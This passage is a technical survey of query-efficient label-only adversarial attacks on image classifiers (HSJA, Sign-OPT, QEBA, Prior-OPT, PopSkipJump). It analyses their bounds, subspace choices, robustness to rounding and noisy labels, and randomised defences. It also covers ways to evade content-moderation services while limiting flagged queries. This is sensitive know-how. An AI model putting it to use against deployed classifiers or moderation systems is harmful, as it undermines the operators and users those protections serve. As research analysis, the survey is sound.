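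In a December 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues analyse attacks that search over directions from the target image. Let f(θ) be the distance from the target image to the boundary in direction θ. Sign-OPT lowers f by ordinary gradient descent with estimated gradients. Their method, ARS-OPT, adds a form of momentum. It keeps a second vector that accumulates past gradients, estimates the gradient at a point between this vector and the current direction, and uses the estimate to update both.

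The momentum update needs a gradient estimate whose length and direction are both correct on average. Xu and colleagues get one by measuring how f changes along the signed sum of the probes and multiplying the result by d/((2/π)(B − 1) + 1). For 100 probes on a 224×224 image, this factor is about 2,350, so each estimate is extremely noisy.

For an idealised version of the algorithm, and for a smooth and convex f, they prove that the expected excess of f over its minimum falls as O(1/T²), where T is the number of iterations. Their corresponding rate for Sign-OPT is O(ln T/T). The full bound shows how d and B enter. If m = ((2/π)(B − 1) + 1)/d is the mean squared cosine of an estimate, then

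(expected excess after T iterations) · (1 + T·m·√γ₀/(2√L))² ≤ (initial excess) + (γ₀/2)·‖θ₀ − θ*‖²,

where L bounds the smoothness constant of f, γ₀ is a positive number that the attacker chooses, θ₀ is the initial direction and θ* the best one. For large batches, T·m is about 2Q/(πd), the same ratio as in the flat-boundary formula. Here too, the number of probes matters and the batch size hardly does.

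The faster rate helps only at very large budgets. A smooth function's initial excess is at most L·‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/2, so even with the best γ₀, the bound can't guarantee an improvement of more than a factor of 1 + (T·m)²/4. To guarantee that the excess halves, T·m must be at least 2, which takes about πd probes, or roughly 470,000 for a 224×224 image and 9,700 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet experiments in the same paper stop at 20,000 queries, where the guaranteed improvement is less than 1%.

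The convexity assumption is a more basic problem, because f can't satisfy it. Convexity requires that f at the midpoint between two vectors be no larger than the average of its values at the two. Suppose the boundary is flat and horizontal, at distance h. For the vector (0, 1), which points straight at it, f is h. For (9, 9), at 45°, f is 1.41h. At the midpoint (4.5, 5), f is 1.35h, which is larger than the average of 1.21h. For any boundary, f depends only on the direction of θ, so it can be convex only if it is constant. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for trying momentum, but whether ARS-OPT needs fewer queries has to be tested experimentally.

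### How few queries could any attack need?

All these results concern particular algorithms, whereas a lower bound would apply to every possible attack that uses only yes-or-no answers.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove such bounds by counting. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training data. There are at most 2^Q possible sequences of Q yes-or-no answers, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^Q responses. If each response works against at most a small share s of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attacker needs at least log₂(p/s) queries to succeed with probability p.

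One of Głuch and Urbanke's examples is close to the flat-boundary model. The data lie on two concentric spheres, and the classifier is wrong only on a cap covering 1% of one sphere. A randomly oriented flat cut separates the cap from the rest of the sphere. They prove that an attacker who wants to exploit nearly all of the possible errors needs a number of queries proportional to d, and they give an attack that achieves this order. Unlike in HSJA, the attacker uses the queries to learn about the classifier as a whole and must then perturb every data point without further queries.

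The same counting argument gives an explicit limit for a single image and a flat boundary whose direction is uniformly random. A perturbation of size h/s succeeds only if its cosine to the gradient is at least s. For s above zero, this holds for at most a share ½(1 − s²)^((d−1)/2) of all directions. If the attacker is to succeed at least half the time, 2^Q times this share must be at least ½. The median distance therefore can't be smaller than

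h / √(1 − 4^(−Q/(d−1))).

For d = 150,528, the limit is 4.7h after 5,000 queries and 2.4h after 20,000. The flat-boundary formula for full-space probes gives 6.9h and 3.6h, respectively. When Q is much smaller than d, the loop needs about 2.2 times the minimum number of queries implied by the limit to reach the same perturbation size. Choosing each probe based on earlier answers, or combining the answers with a better method than averaging, could therefore save at most slightly more than half of the queries.

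In QEBA's subspace, the predicted distance after 5,000 queries is 4.0h, which is below the limit of 4.7h. This is possible because the limit applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient's direction, whereas the choice of subspace relies on prior knowledge. On a flat boundary, only such prior knowledge can save much more than half of the queries.

More complicated boundaries can be far harder to attack. Głuch and Urbanke study a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example, on data from two parallel line segments in a plane. The number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because an attacker who knows one part of the boundary can infer little about the rest. Two binary searches would be enough to locate a straight-line boundary. They conjecture that for natural tasks, an attacker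 needs at most a number of queries polynomial in d to defeat a linear classifier.

The limit for a flat boundary also assumes that each query returns only a yes or no. A label from 1,000 classes can carry up to ten times as much information, but HSJA and its successors use only whether it is the label the attacker wants.

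## Choosing the subspace and its dimension

The attacker has to choose the number of directions in the subspace, and which ones, before sending the first probe. The simplest constructions assume that the classifier's gradients are smooth, and the others assume that they resemble the gradients of reference models.

### Smooth subspaces

Li and colleagues make each probe by drawing a random 56×56 colour image and enlarging it to 224×224 by bilinear interpolation, so neighbouring pixels have similar values. The method captures much of the gradient if neighbouring entries of the gradient are similar too.

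QEBA's second construction uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. In a row of N pixels, numbered from 0, wave j has the value

cos((i + ½)·jπ/N)

at pixel i, up to a constant factor. Wave 0 is constant, and higher waves oscillate faster. In two dimensions, each pattern is the product of a horizontal and a vertical wave. Li and colleagues keep the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, which again gives 9,408 dimensions. The attacker draws random weights for these patterns, sets all the others to zero and transforms the result back into an image.

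Suppose a row has four pixels and the attacker keeps the two lowest waves. If the gradient is (2, 1, −1, −2), which falls steadily, the captured share ρ is 0.997. If it is (1, −1, 1, −1), which alternates, ρ is 0.38. The subspace keeps half of the dimensions, so the break-even value of ρ is √½, or about 0.71. The alternating gradient falls below this value, so the attacker would do better with unrestricted probes in that case.

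Neither construction needs a reference model or training. The two performed about equally well in QEBA's experiments, which Li and colleagues attribute to both constructions relying on local continuity.

### Subspaces learned from reference models

QEBA's third construction applies principal component analysis (PCA) to gradients that the attacker can compute. PCA finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Li and colleagues averaged each image's gradient over five reference models, did this for 280,000 images, and kept the first 9,408 components. At four bytes per value, the gradients alone take up about 170 gigabytes, so they used a randomized algorithm that processes the data row by row. (They write that the images came from ImageNet's validation set, but that set contains only 50,000.)

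This subspace did no better than the two smooth ones. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients are too few to find good components in 150,528 dimensions.

A trained decoder can favour the more important directions, whereas QEBA samples all its components equally. For PSBA, Zhang and colleagues use a progressive GAN, which first learns to generate very small gradient images and then gains new layers that double the width and height. They trained it on reference gradients, as Li and colleagues did for NonLinear-BA. For ImageNet, training took about a day on two graphics cards for 28×28 outputs and two days for 224×224.

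The GAN's input is a random vector with 9,408 entries, but an output of 28×28 pixels has only 2,352 colour values. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the output to full size, so all the probes lie in a space of at most 2,352 dimensions. PSBA's smallest networks rely on the gradient being smooth.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (April 2026) uses far less data. It needs 9,000 images and one reference model, DenseNet-121. An explanation method such as Grad-CAM marks the parts of each image that mattered most to the reference model's decision. The attacker multiplies the reference model's gradient by this map and trains an autoencoder to reproduce both the original gradient and the masked one. The decoder supplies the random directions for an existing attack such as HSJA.

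### Adding reference gradients to random directions

Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, by Ma and colleagues, use reference gradients directly as probe directions. Like Sign-OPT, they estimate the gradient of the distance from the target image to the boundary along a ray. At a boundary point, this gradient is parallel to the component of ∇S perpendicular to the ray.

To get this gradient from a reference model, the attacker first searches along the ray for the point where the reference model's label changes, which uses no queries. Ma and colleagues prove that the gradient of the distance is proportional to the gradient of the reference model's difference function with respect to the ray's direction, taken while the distance is held fixed at its value there. The proof requires the difference function to change at a nonzero rate as the ray crosses the boundary.

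In a targeted attack, the ray may never reach the target class in the reference model. In that case, Ma and colleagues use whichever wrong label the reference model gives slightly beyond the attacked classifier's boundary, so the resulting gradient may belong to a boundary between a different pair of classes.

The attacker combines s reference gradients with B − s random directions and makes them all perpendicular to one another. Let α_i be the cosine similarity between the i-th reference direction and the true gradient, and let A be the sum of the squares α_i². Prior-Sign-OPT, which gives every direction the same weight, has an expected cosine of

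(1/√B) · (Σ|α_i| + 0.80·(B − s)·√((1 − A)/(d − s))).

If a single reference gradient points exactly along the true gradient, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients falls to 1/√B for B directions, or 0.07 for 200, because the other 199 directions are random and only add noise. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions, Ma and colleagues calculate that one reference gradient improves on Sign-OPT only if its cosine with the true gradient is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

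Prior-OPT first combines the random directions into one vector. It then measures how the distance to the boundary changes along this vector and along each reference gradient, and uses these changes as weights. The mean squared cosine is

A + (1 − A) · ((2/π)(B − s − 1) + 1)/(d − s).

The first term comes from the reference gradients, and the second is Sign-OPT's formula applied to the part of the gradient they miss. For a 224×224 image, 200 directions and one reference gradient with a cosine of 0.1, the root mean square cosine is 0.104, compared with 0.029 for Sign-OPT.

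Ma and colleagues show that, for the same number of directions, Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT if A exceeds about 2s/(πd). For one reference gradient, this means a cosine above 0.0021, the average for a random direction. But the comparison doesn't count the queries needed to find the weights, each of which requires a binary search on the classifier under attack. If a search takes 15 queries, a single reference gradient needs a cosine of about 0.011, which is still low, for Prior-OPT to be worth the extra queries.

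In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, Prior-OPT reached the following mean l2 distances.

| Attack | ResNet-101, 1,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 1,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 37.2 | 4.8 | 86.4 | 9.9 |
| Prior-OPT, one reference model | 18.4 | 2.2 | 69.4 | 9.6 |
| Prior-OPT, two | 17.4 | 2.0 | 41.2 | 4.9 |
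| Prior-OPT, five | 15.6 | 1.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 |

The choice of reference model matters a great deal. The first reference model, ResNet-50, more than halved the distance for ResNet-101, which has a similar architecture, but helped little against the Swin Transformer. The large improvement against Swin came with the second reference model, ConViT, which is also a transformer.

Targeted attacks don't follow the theory as well. Against another transformer, ViT, Prior-OPT with two reference models reached a distance of 12.7 after 20,000 queries, while plain Sign-OPT reached 8.3 and Prior-Sign-OPT 7.5. This may be partly because the reference gradients were taken at the wrong boundary. Bad reference gradients affect Prior-Sign-OPT less because each is only one of 200 equally weighted directions.

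### Evidence that gradients concentrate

To test whether gradients are smooth, Zhang and colleagues applied the DCT to ten gradients of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted the coefficients from low to high frequency. All ten had large coefficients at low frequencies and a long tail of small ones. They also averaged the absolute coefficients over 1,000 images for each of six networks and found the same pattern on all four datasets. The ImageNet and CelebA results are more convincing, because the enlarged CIFAR-10 and MNIST images contained almost no fine detail for a classifier to use.

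A long tail of small coefficients can still contain most of the gradient's squared length, because ρ² depends on the sum of the squared coefficients. With QEBA's figure of ρ = 0.5 for a sixteenth of the dimensions, the average squared coefficient is five times as large inside the subspace as outside, yet three quarters of the gradient's squared length lies outside.

Zhang and colleagues also tested low frequencies in an attack. Their GAN with full-size 224×224 outputs performed nearly the worst of all the output sizes. Keeping only the lowest frequencies of its outputs improved the attack a lot, and on MNIST the filtered version beat every earlier method they tried.

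*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* offers a proof that adversarial perturbations are "inherently low-rank". Near an image x, the classifier's scores are approximately linear, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where the Jacobian J has one row per class. Let w be the row of the strongest competing class minus the row of the correct class, and m the gap between their scores. The smallest perturbation that closes the gap is

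δ = m·w/‖w‖².

This is a combination of two rows of J, so it lies in the span of all the rows, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. Each step of a gradient-based attack is also a combination of the rows of J at the current image.

The argument is correct for a single image, but it doesn't give an attacker a subspace to choose in advance. J changes from image to image, and it can change as an attack modifies the image. If a sphere separates a classifier's two classes, the gradient of S at any one boundary point spans a single dimension, but the gradients over the whole sphere point in every direction, so no small subspace contains them all. Under the bound, the gradients at 151 ImageNet images could together span the entire image space. An attacker would also need the attacked classifier's Jacobian to find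 the subspace at even one image.

The paper's rank measurements don't settle the matter either. They cover two white-box attacks on five classifiers, with 1,000 images each, and compare singular values, which describe how well a few simple patterns can approximate a matrix. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. The matrices appear to be the colour channels of individual images, and low rank in this sense doesn't imply that the perturbations share a small subspace. For example, a perturbation that changes one pixel has rank 1, but all the single-pixel perturbations together span the whole image space.

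In another test, the researchers rebuilt the perturbations of the C&W attack from the top 20% of their singular values. The median l2 distance rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. If they rescaled each rebuilt perturbation until the label changed, and the boundary was flat, the top 20% must have contained about 87% of the squared length, compared with about 54% for random noise. This suggests that the perturbations have structure, but the test treats each image separately.

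The attack experiments are better evidence of shared directions, because they use one decoder for all the attacked images. The table gives the median l2 distances for untargeted attacks on 100 images per classifier, with Grad-CAM as the explanation method.

| Classifier and data | HSJA | HSJA with decoder | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 | 5.57 | 1.71 |
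| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 5.32 | 2.46 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 2.64 | 0.82 | 3.05 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-34, cars | 2.94 | 2.51 | 3.09 | 2.23 |

On the bird classifier, plain HSJA needed about 10,000 queries to find perturbations smaller than 2 for a third of the images, and HSJA with the decoder needed fewer than 1,000. The gain on cars was much smaller. The decoder also reduced the perturbation size for targeted HSJA, from 9.14 to 3.64 on birds and from 4.14 to 2.78 on ViT.

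The decoder helped even when its training data had little to do with the classifier under attack. On a bird classifier trained from scratch, plain HSJA reached a median distance of 1.81. The distance fell to 0.58 with a decoder trained on gradients for ImageNet photographs, 0.79 with one trained on gradients for pictures of cars, and 0.75 with one trained on gradients for faces. Reducing the ImageNet set from 9,000 images to 1,000 raised the distance only to 0.72.

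If gradients for faces help against a bird classifier, the shared structure must be very general, and smoothness is the most likely candidate. But the paper doesn't compare its decoder with a bilinear or DCT subspace, so it is unclear how much the reference gradients help beyond providing smoothness.

The paper includes a comparison with PCA, which performed about as badly as the unmodified attack. The researchers conclude that a nonlinear method captures gradients better. However, they extracted 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 images, and 9,000 vectors span at most 9,000 dimensions. PCA therefore kept every direction in the data, including the noise, and the attack presumably sampled them all equally. By contrast, QEBA's PCA subspace, built from about 30 gradients per component, clearly outperformed HSJA.

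### How many dimensions to keep

A smaller subspace reduces the random error but captures less of the gradient, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that there must be a best dimension in between. For a linear map and a flat boundary, they define it as the n that maximises

ρ · (1 − C·n²·ln(n/p)),

where C is a constant and p is the probability that the bound fails. The expression comes from their bound for a finite number of probes, which greatly overstates the sampling error. With 100 probes and p = 0.05, it is positive only for n up to 8, so it can't be used to choose a dimension in practice.

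The flat-boundary formula gives more realistic values. After Q queries, the distance is about (h/ρ)·√(1 + πn/(2Q)), where h is the smallest possible perturbation size. To find the best n, we need to know how ρ grows with n. The only figure available is QEBA's ρ = 0.5 at n = d/16. A simple curve through this point, which also reaches 1 at n = d, is

ρ² = √(n/d).

The distance is then smallest at n = 2Q/π, which is about 640 dimensions for 1,000 queries, 3,200 for 5,000 and 12,700 for 20,000. These numbers are extrapolations from a single reported value, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. The next table shows the predicted distances if the subspace consists of small colour images enlarged to 224×224.

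| Size of the small image | n | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 588 | 5.5h | 4.4h | 4.1h |
| 28×28 | 2,352 | 6.1h | 3.7h | 3.1h |
| 56×56 | 9,408 | 7.9h | 4.0h | 2.6h |
| 112×112 | 37,632 | 11.0h | 5.1h | 2.8h |
| 224×224 (full space) | 150,528 | 15.4h | 6.9h | 3.6h |

The best subspace size doubles from one column to the next, but an attacker doesn't need to match it exactly. Under this curve, using four times or a quarter of the best number of dimensions makes the distance only 12% larger. Using sixteen times or a sixteenth of the best number makes it 46% larger.

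PSBA chooses the size of its GAN's output by testing on ten pairs of source and target images. Zhang and colleagues attack each pair for ten iterations of 100 probes, first with 7×7 outputs, then with 14×14, 28×28 and so on, and stop when a larger size gives a higher average MSE. The search would stop too early if the MSE rose and then fell again at a larger size. They do not determine when this can happen.

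The search also uses queries. To settle on 28×28, the attacker tests four sizes on ten pairs, which takes about 40,000 queries, or 800 per pair when spread over the 50 image pairs in each experiment. That is a large overhead for an attack meant to work within 1,000 or 2,000 queries, though it matters less to someone attacking thousands of images.

For ResNet-18, the best size was 28×28 on all four datasets. This is unsurprising for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose original images are 28×28 and 32×32 pixels. Against the face-comparison service Face++, the best size was 56×56, with a GAN trained on ImageNet gradients. Zhang and colleagues also tested eight other networks and describe the best size as stable and usually 28×28. It was 28×28 for 23 of the 27 combinations of network and dataset outside ImageNet, but on ImageNet all eight of the other networks did best at 56×56. An attacker who saved queries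 by running the search on their own ResNet-18 would therefore have picked the wrong size for most of the ImageNet classifiers tested.

Both sizes are larger than the 640 dimensions that the formula suggests for 1,000 queries. One possible reason is that QEBA's ρ of 0.5 is too high. If ρ² = (n/d)^a, the best dimension is

n = (a/(1 − a)) · 2Q/π.

ρ could be about 0.36 at n = d/16, based on the cosines that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet for their nonlinear attack. That value gives a = 0.74 and a best dimension of about 1,800 for 1,000 queries. The nearest size is 28×28.

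A lower ρ can't easily explain the 56×56 results. For 56×56 to beat 28×28 after 1,000 queries, ρ² would have to grow at least 3.4-fold when the dimension quadruples, which is close to the fourfold growth for a random subspace. More likely, the formula doesn't fit PSBA's GAN, because it assumes equal sensitivity in all directions. A GAN with unequal sensitivity has a lower effective dimension than its output size suggests, so a larger output needs fewer extra queries than the formula predicts.

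Later attacks often keep QEBA's reduction factor of 4 at every query budget. Under the curve with ρ² = √(n/d), this factor is almost ideal at 20,000 queries, but it makes the distance 7% larger than necessary at 5,000 queries and 43% larger at 1,000. Attackers with small budgets would therefore gain most from a smaller subspace.

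## When labels are noisy, pixels are rounded or queries cost different amounts

The formulas so far assume that pixel values are continuous, that an image always gets the same label, and that every query costs the same. Many real classifiers accept only whole-number pixel values, some randomly return different labels for the same image, and some services penalise queries that return particular labels.

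### Rounded pixels

HSJA's probes change colour values by far less than the gap between the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, which is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 12.3 from the target image, a probe has a radius of about 0.00008 and changes a typical colour value by 0.0000002, or about 1/19,000 of that gap.

Rounding makes such probes useless. If the boundary image consists of whole levels, every probe rounds back to it, so all 100 queries return the same answer. If its values lie between levels, rounding moves each by a root mean square of 0.29 levels, or a distance of 0.44 over the whole image. The part of this movement towards or away from the boundary is a distance of about 0.0011. The rounded probes differ from one another in only a few colour values, so nearly all of them land on the same side of the boundary.

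δ must also be about 0.44 for a probe to move as far towards or away from the boundary as the rounding error does, which is 5,400 times HSJA's setting. This minimum doesn't shrink as the attack progresses. When the target image is 3.9 away, the minimum is already a ninth of that distance.

Curvature matters at a probe radius this large. In the earlier curvature example, the guaranteed cosine stayed close to its flat-boundary value up to about 250 times HSJA's radius, but at 5,400 times the guarantee is useless. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 12.3, curvature alone would put a probe of length 0.44 at a distance of 0.0078 from the boundary. That is seven times the 0.0011 that the probe typically moves perpendicular to the boundary, so almost all probes would get the same label. HSJA's insensitivity to the probe radius on small images suggests that real boundaries may be much flatter.

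For their attacks on live services, Li and colleagues round each probe before sending it and average the directions they actually sent:

G = (1/B) · Σ φ(P(x + δu_b)) · u′_b, with δu′_b = P(x + δu_b) − x,

where P rounds every colour value to the nearest level. If a value of 100 levels should rise by 0.7, the classifier sees 101, and the corrected average records a change of 1 instead of 0.7. If it should rise by 0.3, the classifier sees 100 and the average records no change. The correction therefore can't restore probes that rounding has erased, and it does nothing about curvature.

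The correction may even be slightly harmful in a subspace. Suppose the rounding errors behave like independent random noise and δ is 0.44. In the full image space, 100 probes give a cosine of 0.015 without the correction and 0.021 with it, the same as for continuous pixels. In QEBA's subspace with ρ = 0.5, the cosine is 0.041 for continuous pixels, 0.037 for rounded pixels without the correction and 0.033 with it. The correction averages the rounded directions, which contain noise in all 150,528 dimensions, so it brings back some of the random error that the subspace was meant to exclude. At twice the radius, the cosine is within 8% of the continuous value with or without the correction.

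Rounding the finished adversarial example is a smaller problem. It can undo the attack by pushing an image very close to the boundary back across it, as *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) describes for white-box attacks. But moving the image only a few thousandths further from the boundary makes this unlikely, and at a distance of 3.9 the rounding error adds less than 1% to the perturbation size.

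Attacks with larger steps tolerate rounding better. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) presents a score-based attack that takes steps of 0.08 on CIFAR-10, and rounding after every step only slightly increased its distances and query counts. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark run on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, found that black-box attacks do better if they round after every iteration than if they round only at the end. It also compared four label-only attacks on rounded images, including QEBA, GeoDA and SurFree. SurFree, which searches along circular arcs instead of estimating a gradient, reached much smaller distances than the other three. This may be partly because SurFree needs no tiny probes, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

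### Random labels

Suppose the classifier returns the wrong sign for a random share p of all queries. The expected answer to a probe is then

(1 − p)·φ + p·(−φ) = (1 − 2p)·φ.

The part of the average that points along the gradient shrinks by the factor 1 − 2p. The random error stays the same, because each probe still enters the average at full length with a plus or minus sign. The cosine for independent probes in the full space becomes

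1 / √(1 + πd/(2B(1 − 2p)²)),

so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many probes for the same accuracy. That is 1.2 times as many at 5% flips, 1.6 times at 10%, 4 times at 25% and 100 times at 45%.

Extra queries are more useful for new probes than for repeating old ones. When 5% of labels are flipped, querying each probe three times and taking the majority label reduces the error rate to 0.7% but triples the number of queries. Using 23% more probes improves the gradient estimate just as much.

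On a flat boundary, the same factor applies to the whole attack, so Q(1 − 2p)² replaces Q in the formula for the final distance. Noise of this kind acts like a smaller query budget and does not change the floor h/ρ. The formula also predicts that batch size hardly matters, which held in tests without noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HSJA's batches by up to five and found no visible difference in the distance reached with a given total number of queries.

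The binary search is much more fragile. A wrong label makes it discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, and later steps can't recover it. If each label has a 5% chance of being flipped, the chance that all 26 halvings get the right label is 26%. Even an error at the twentieth halving can leave the search more than 50 times HSJA's tolerance away from the boundary, so that all the probes get the same label.

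An attacker who allows for errors can still search cheaply. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the number of queries needed to find one of N positions as about

log₂N / (1 − H(p)), with H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

When 5% of labels are flipped, this is 36 queries instead of 26. A lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) also accounts for the allowed chance of failure, and is about 40 queries when that chance is 1%. Majority voting takes far more queries. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), the number of repetitions grows as 1/(½ − p)², and here the attacker would have to make each query seven times, for a total of 182.

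### PopSkipJump

These search results assume the same error rate everywhere, but many random classifiers are most uncertain near the boundary. PopSkipJump, the attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, uses a model with both kinds of noise. At position x on the line between the two images, the probability that the classifier returns the target image's original label is

p + (1 − 2p) · σ(s·(x − z)).

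Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, z is the position of the boundary and s is the steepness of the transition. If s is infinite, the random flips are the only remaining noise.

The attack starts with a range of possible values for z, s and p, sends each query where the answer should be most informative, and updates the range. It stops searching when ten more queries would save no more than ten probes in the next gradient estimate. It uses the estimated noise to calculate how many probes it needs to match the cosine that HSJA would get from noiseless labels.

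Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it on 500 MNIST digits with a classifier that replaced some of its labels at random. The table gives the median distance relative to HSJA without noise, followed by the median number of queries.

| Attack | No noise | 5% of labels replaced | 10% of labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 0.98 (14,270) | 1.03 (17,856) | 1.07 (17,931) |
| HSJA | 1 (12,844) | 3.5 (13,333) | 6.0 (13,108) |
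| HSJA, majority of three | 0.97 (38,532) | 1.2 (42,009) | 2.2 (40,813) |
| Boundary Attack | 0.75 (27,560) | 26 (27,561) | 26 (27,551) |

PopSkipJump needed only 26% more queries at 10% noise, but the formula predicts 56% more probes. One reason is that the classifier replaces a label with a different one at random, so a wrong label usually becomes another wrong label and the sign φ doesn't change. If we count only the replacements that change φ, the formula predicts 27%. At 5% noise it predicts 12%, but the measured increase was 25%, so the agreement at 10% is partly coincidence.

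Gradual transitions are harder to deal with. Suppose the service adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ to every colour value before classifying the image, and a probe typically moves a distance m towards or away from a flat boundary. The noise then multiplies the number of probes needed by

1 + τ²/m².

This factor is about two billion for τ = 0.01, or 2.5 levels, and HSJA's probe radius at a distance of 12.3. It falls to 79 for a radius of 0.44 and to 1.8 for a radius of 4.4. Small probes therefore work as badly with noisy labels as with rounded pixels. PopSkipJump's radius of √d·D/100 suits small images, but on a 224×224 photograph it would place the probes almost four times as far away as the target image.

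*First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) analyses how bias grows with the radius in a closely related problem, where noisy yes-or-no answers compare a function's values at two points. The bias grows in proportion to the radius if the function's gradient changes smoothly, but only with the square of the radius if its second derivatives do too.

A good subspace helps more with such noise than with deterministic labels. In QEBA's subspace with ρ = 0.5, a probe of the same length moves twice as far towards or away from the boundary, which cuts the term τ²/m² to a quarter, in addition to the usual fourfold reduction in probes. At a radius of 0.44 and τ = 0.01, the full space needs about 15 times as many probes as the subspace. If the noise is very strong, the reduction factor approaches (ρ²d/n)², the square of its usual value.

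### Randomised defences

Some defenders add randomness deliberately. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked classifiers that switched off random units (dropout), added noise to the image, or cropped and resized it at random. After 32 iterations, PopSkipJump's distances on these classifiers were about the same as HSJA's on the undefended ones. They conclude that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to label-only attacks, but this is true only if the attacker can make enough queries. At high noise levels an attack could need a million, so randomness protects a service that limits queries.

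Randomness also reduces the defended classifier's accuracy. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) notes that classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of an image become more robust but considerably less accurate as the noise increases, though retraining on noisy images limits the loss. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds the noise to a network's internal features instead. It compares defences at settings that each reduce accuracy by about 1% or 2%, and its tests include the label-only attacks RayS and SignFlip. This is fairer than comparing them at arbitrary noise levels, because any defence can look strong if it is allowed to misclassify enough images.

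Two defences from 2026 avoid the loss of accuracy, but they don't hinder label-only attacks because they never change the top label. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all of a classifier's raw scores by the same random positive number. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, alter the returned probabilities so that gradients estimated from them are misleading. On CIFAR-10, this cut one score-based attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 88% to 4%.

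Javeri and colleagues also tested input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which does affect labels. It lowered the success rate of the same attack to 25% and reduced accuracy by 1%. They point out that attackers can average out random noise with more queries, and the factor 1 + τ²/m² implies the same for label-only attacks.

### Unequal prices

On some services, queries that return one label cost the attacker more than queries that return another. A content-moderation service, for example, may suspend accounts that repeatedly submit images it flags. About half of the probes around a boundary point get the flagged label, so an attack that uses few queries in total can still lead to suspension. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* notes that some defences also detect many highly similar queries. Assigning a fixed cost to each query does not account for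 that risk.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) introduced attacks that trade flagged queries for unflagged ones. They treat unflagged queries as free, and can use about a million of them for every hundred flagged ones. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, instead minimise the total

c*·(flagged queries) + (unflagged queries),

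where c* is the price of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one.

Their search divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c*, with the short part on the unflagged side. A flagged answer is then c* times less likely than an unflagged one, so both contribute equally to the expected cost. In their experiments with c* = 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as this search. Their theorem suggests a saving of order log(c* + 1), which would be tenfold with base-2 logarithms, but it ignores constant factors. Dividing the expected cost of a query by the information it provides gives a 2.9-fold saving, close to the measured 2.5.

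To estimate the gradient, Salmani and colleagues shift the centre of the probes into the unflagged region, so that a share q of the probes, more than half, is unflagged. They weight these probes by 1 − q and the flagged ones by −q. Apart from a factor of two, this is the same as subtracting the mean label, which HSJA does to correct for an accidental offset from the boundary. Here the offset is deliberate.

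The shift affects both the signal and the variance. Let t be the shift divided by the distance a probe typically moves towards or away from the boundary. On a flat boundary, the signal shrinks by exp(−t²/2). The variance of the weights, q(1 − q), shrinks too, but not fast enough to make up for it. Each probe is therefore worth only

exp(−t²) / (4q(1 − q))

of a probe around the boundary point. Its expected price is q + c*(1 − q). Salmani and colleagues choose the shift that gives the highest expected cosine for a given total price.

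For c* = 1,000, a batch of 100 ordinary probes contains about 50 flagged ones and costs 50,050. With the best shift, the same accuracy takes about 1,840 probes, but only seven are flagged, so the batch costs about 9,000. The next table applies the formula to four values of c*. If the distance falls as one over the square root of the budget, as it does on a flat boundary well above the floor, the lower batch cost implies a smaller distance. The last column gives the measured ratio for HSJA on ResNet-50 with only the gradient estimate changed.

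| c* | Flagged share | Probes, relative to ordinary | Total price, relative to ordinary | Predicted distance ratio | Measured distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.3 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 18 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The prediction is accurate except at c* = 1,000, where the budget of 250,000 allows only about 500 ordinary queries, so the search and the starting image have more influence. Adding the new search reduced the distance further, from 14.6 to 12.3, compared with 23.7 for unmodified HSJA.

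The results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, are harder to explain. At c* = 2, the new gradient estimate reduced HSJA's median distance from 18.3 to 2.7, although the formula allows an improvement of only about 3%. Something besides query cost must differ between the two attacks. Possibly the modified version samples from a subspace and plain HSJA doesn't.

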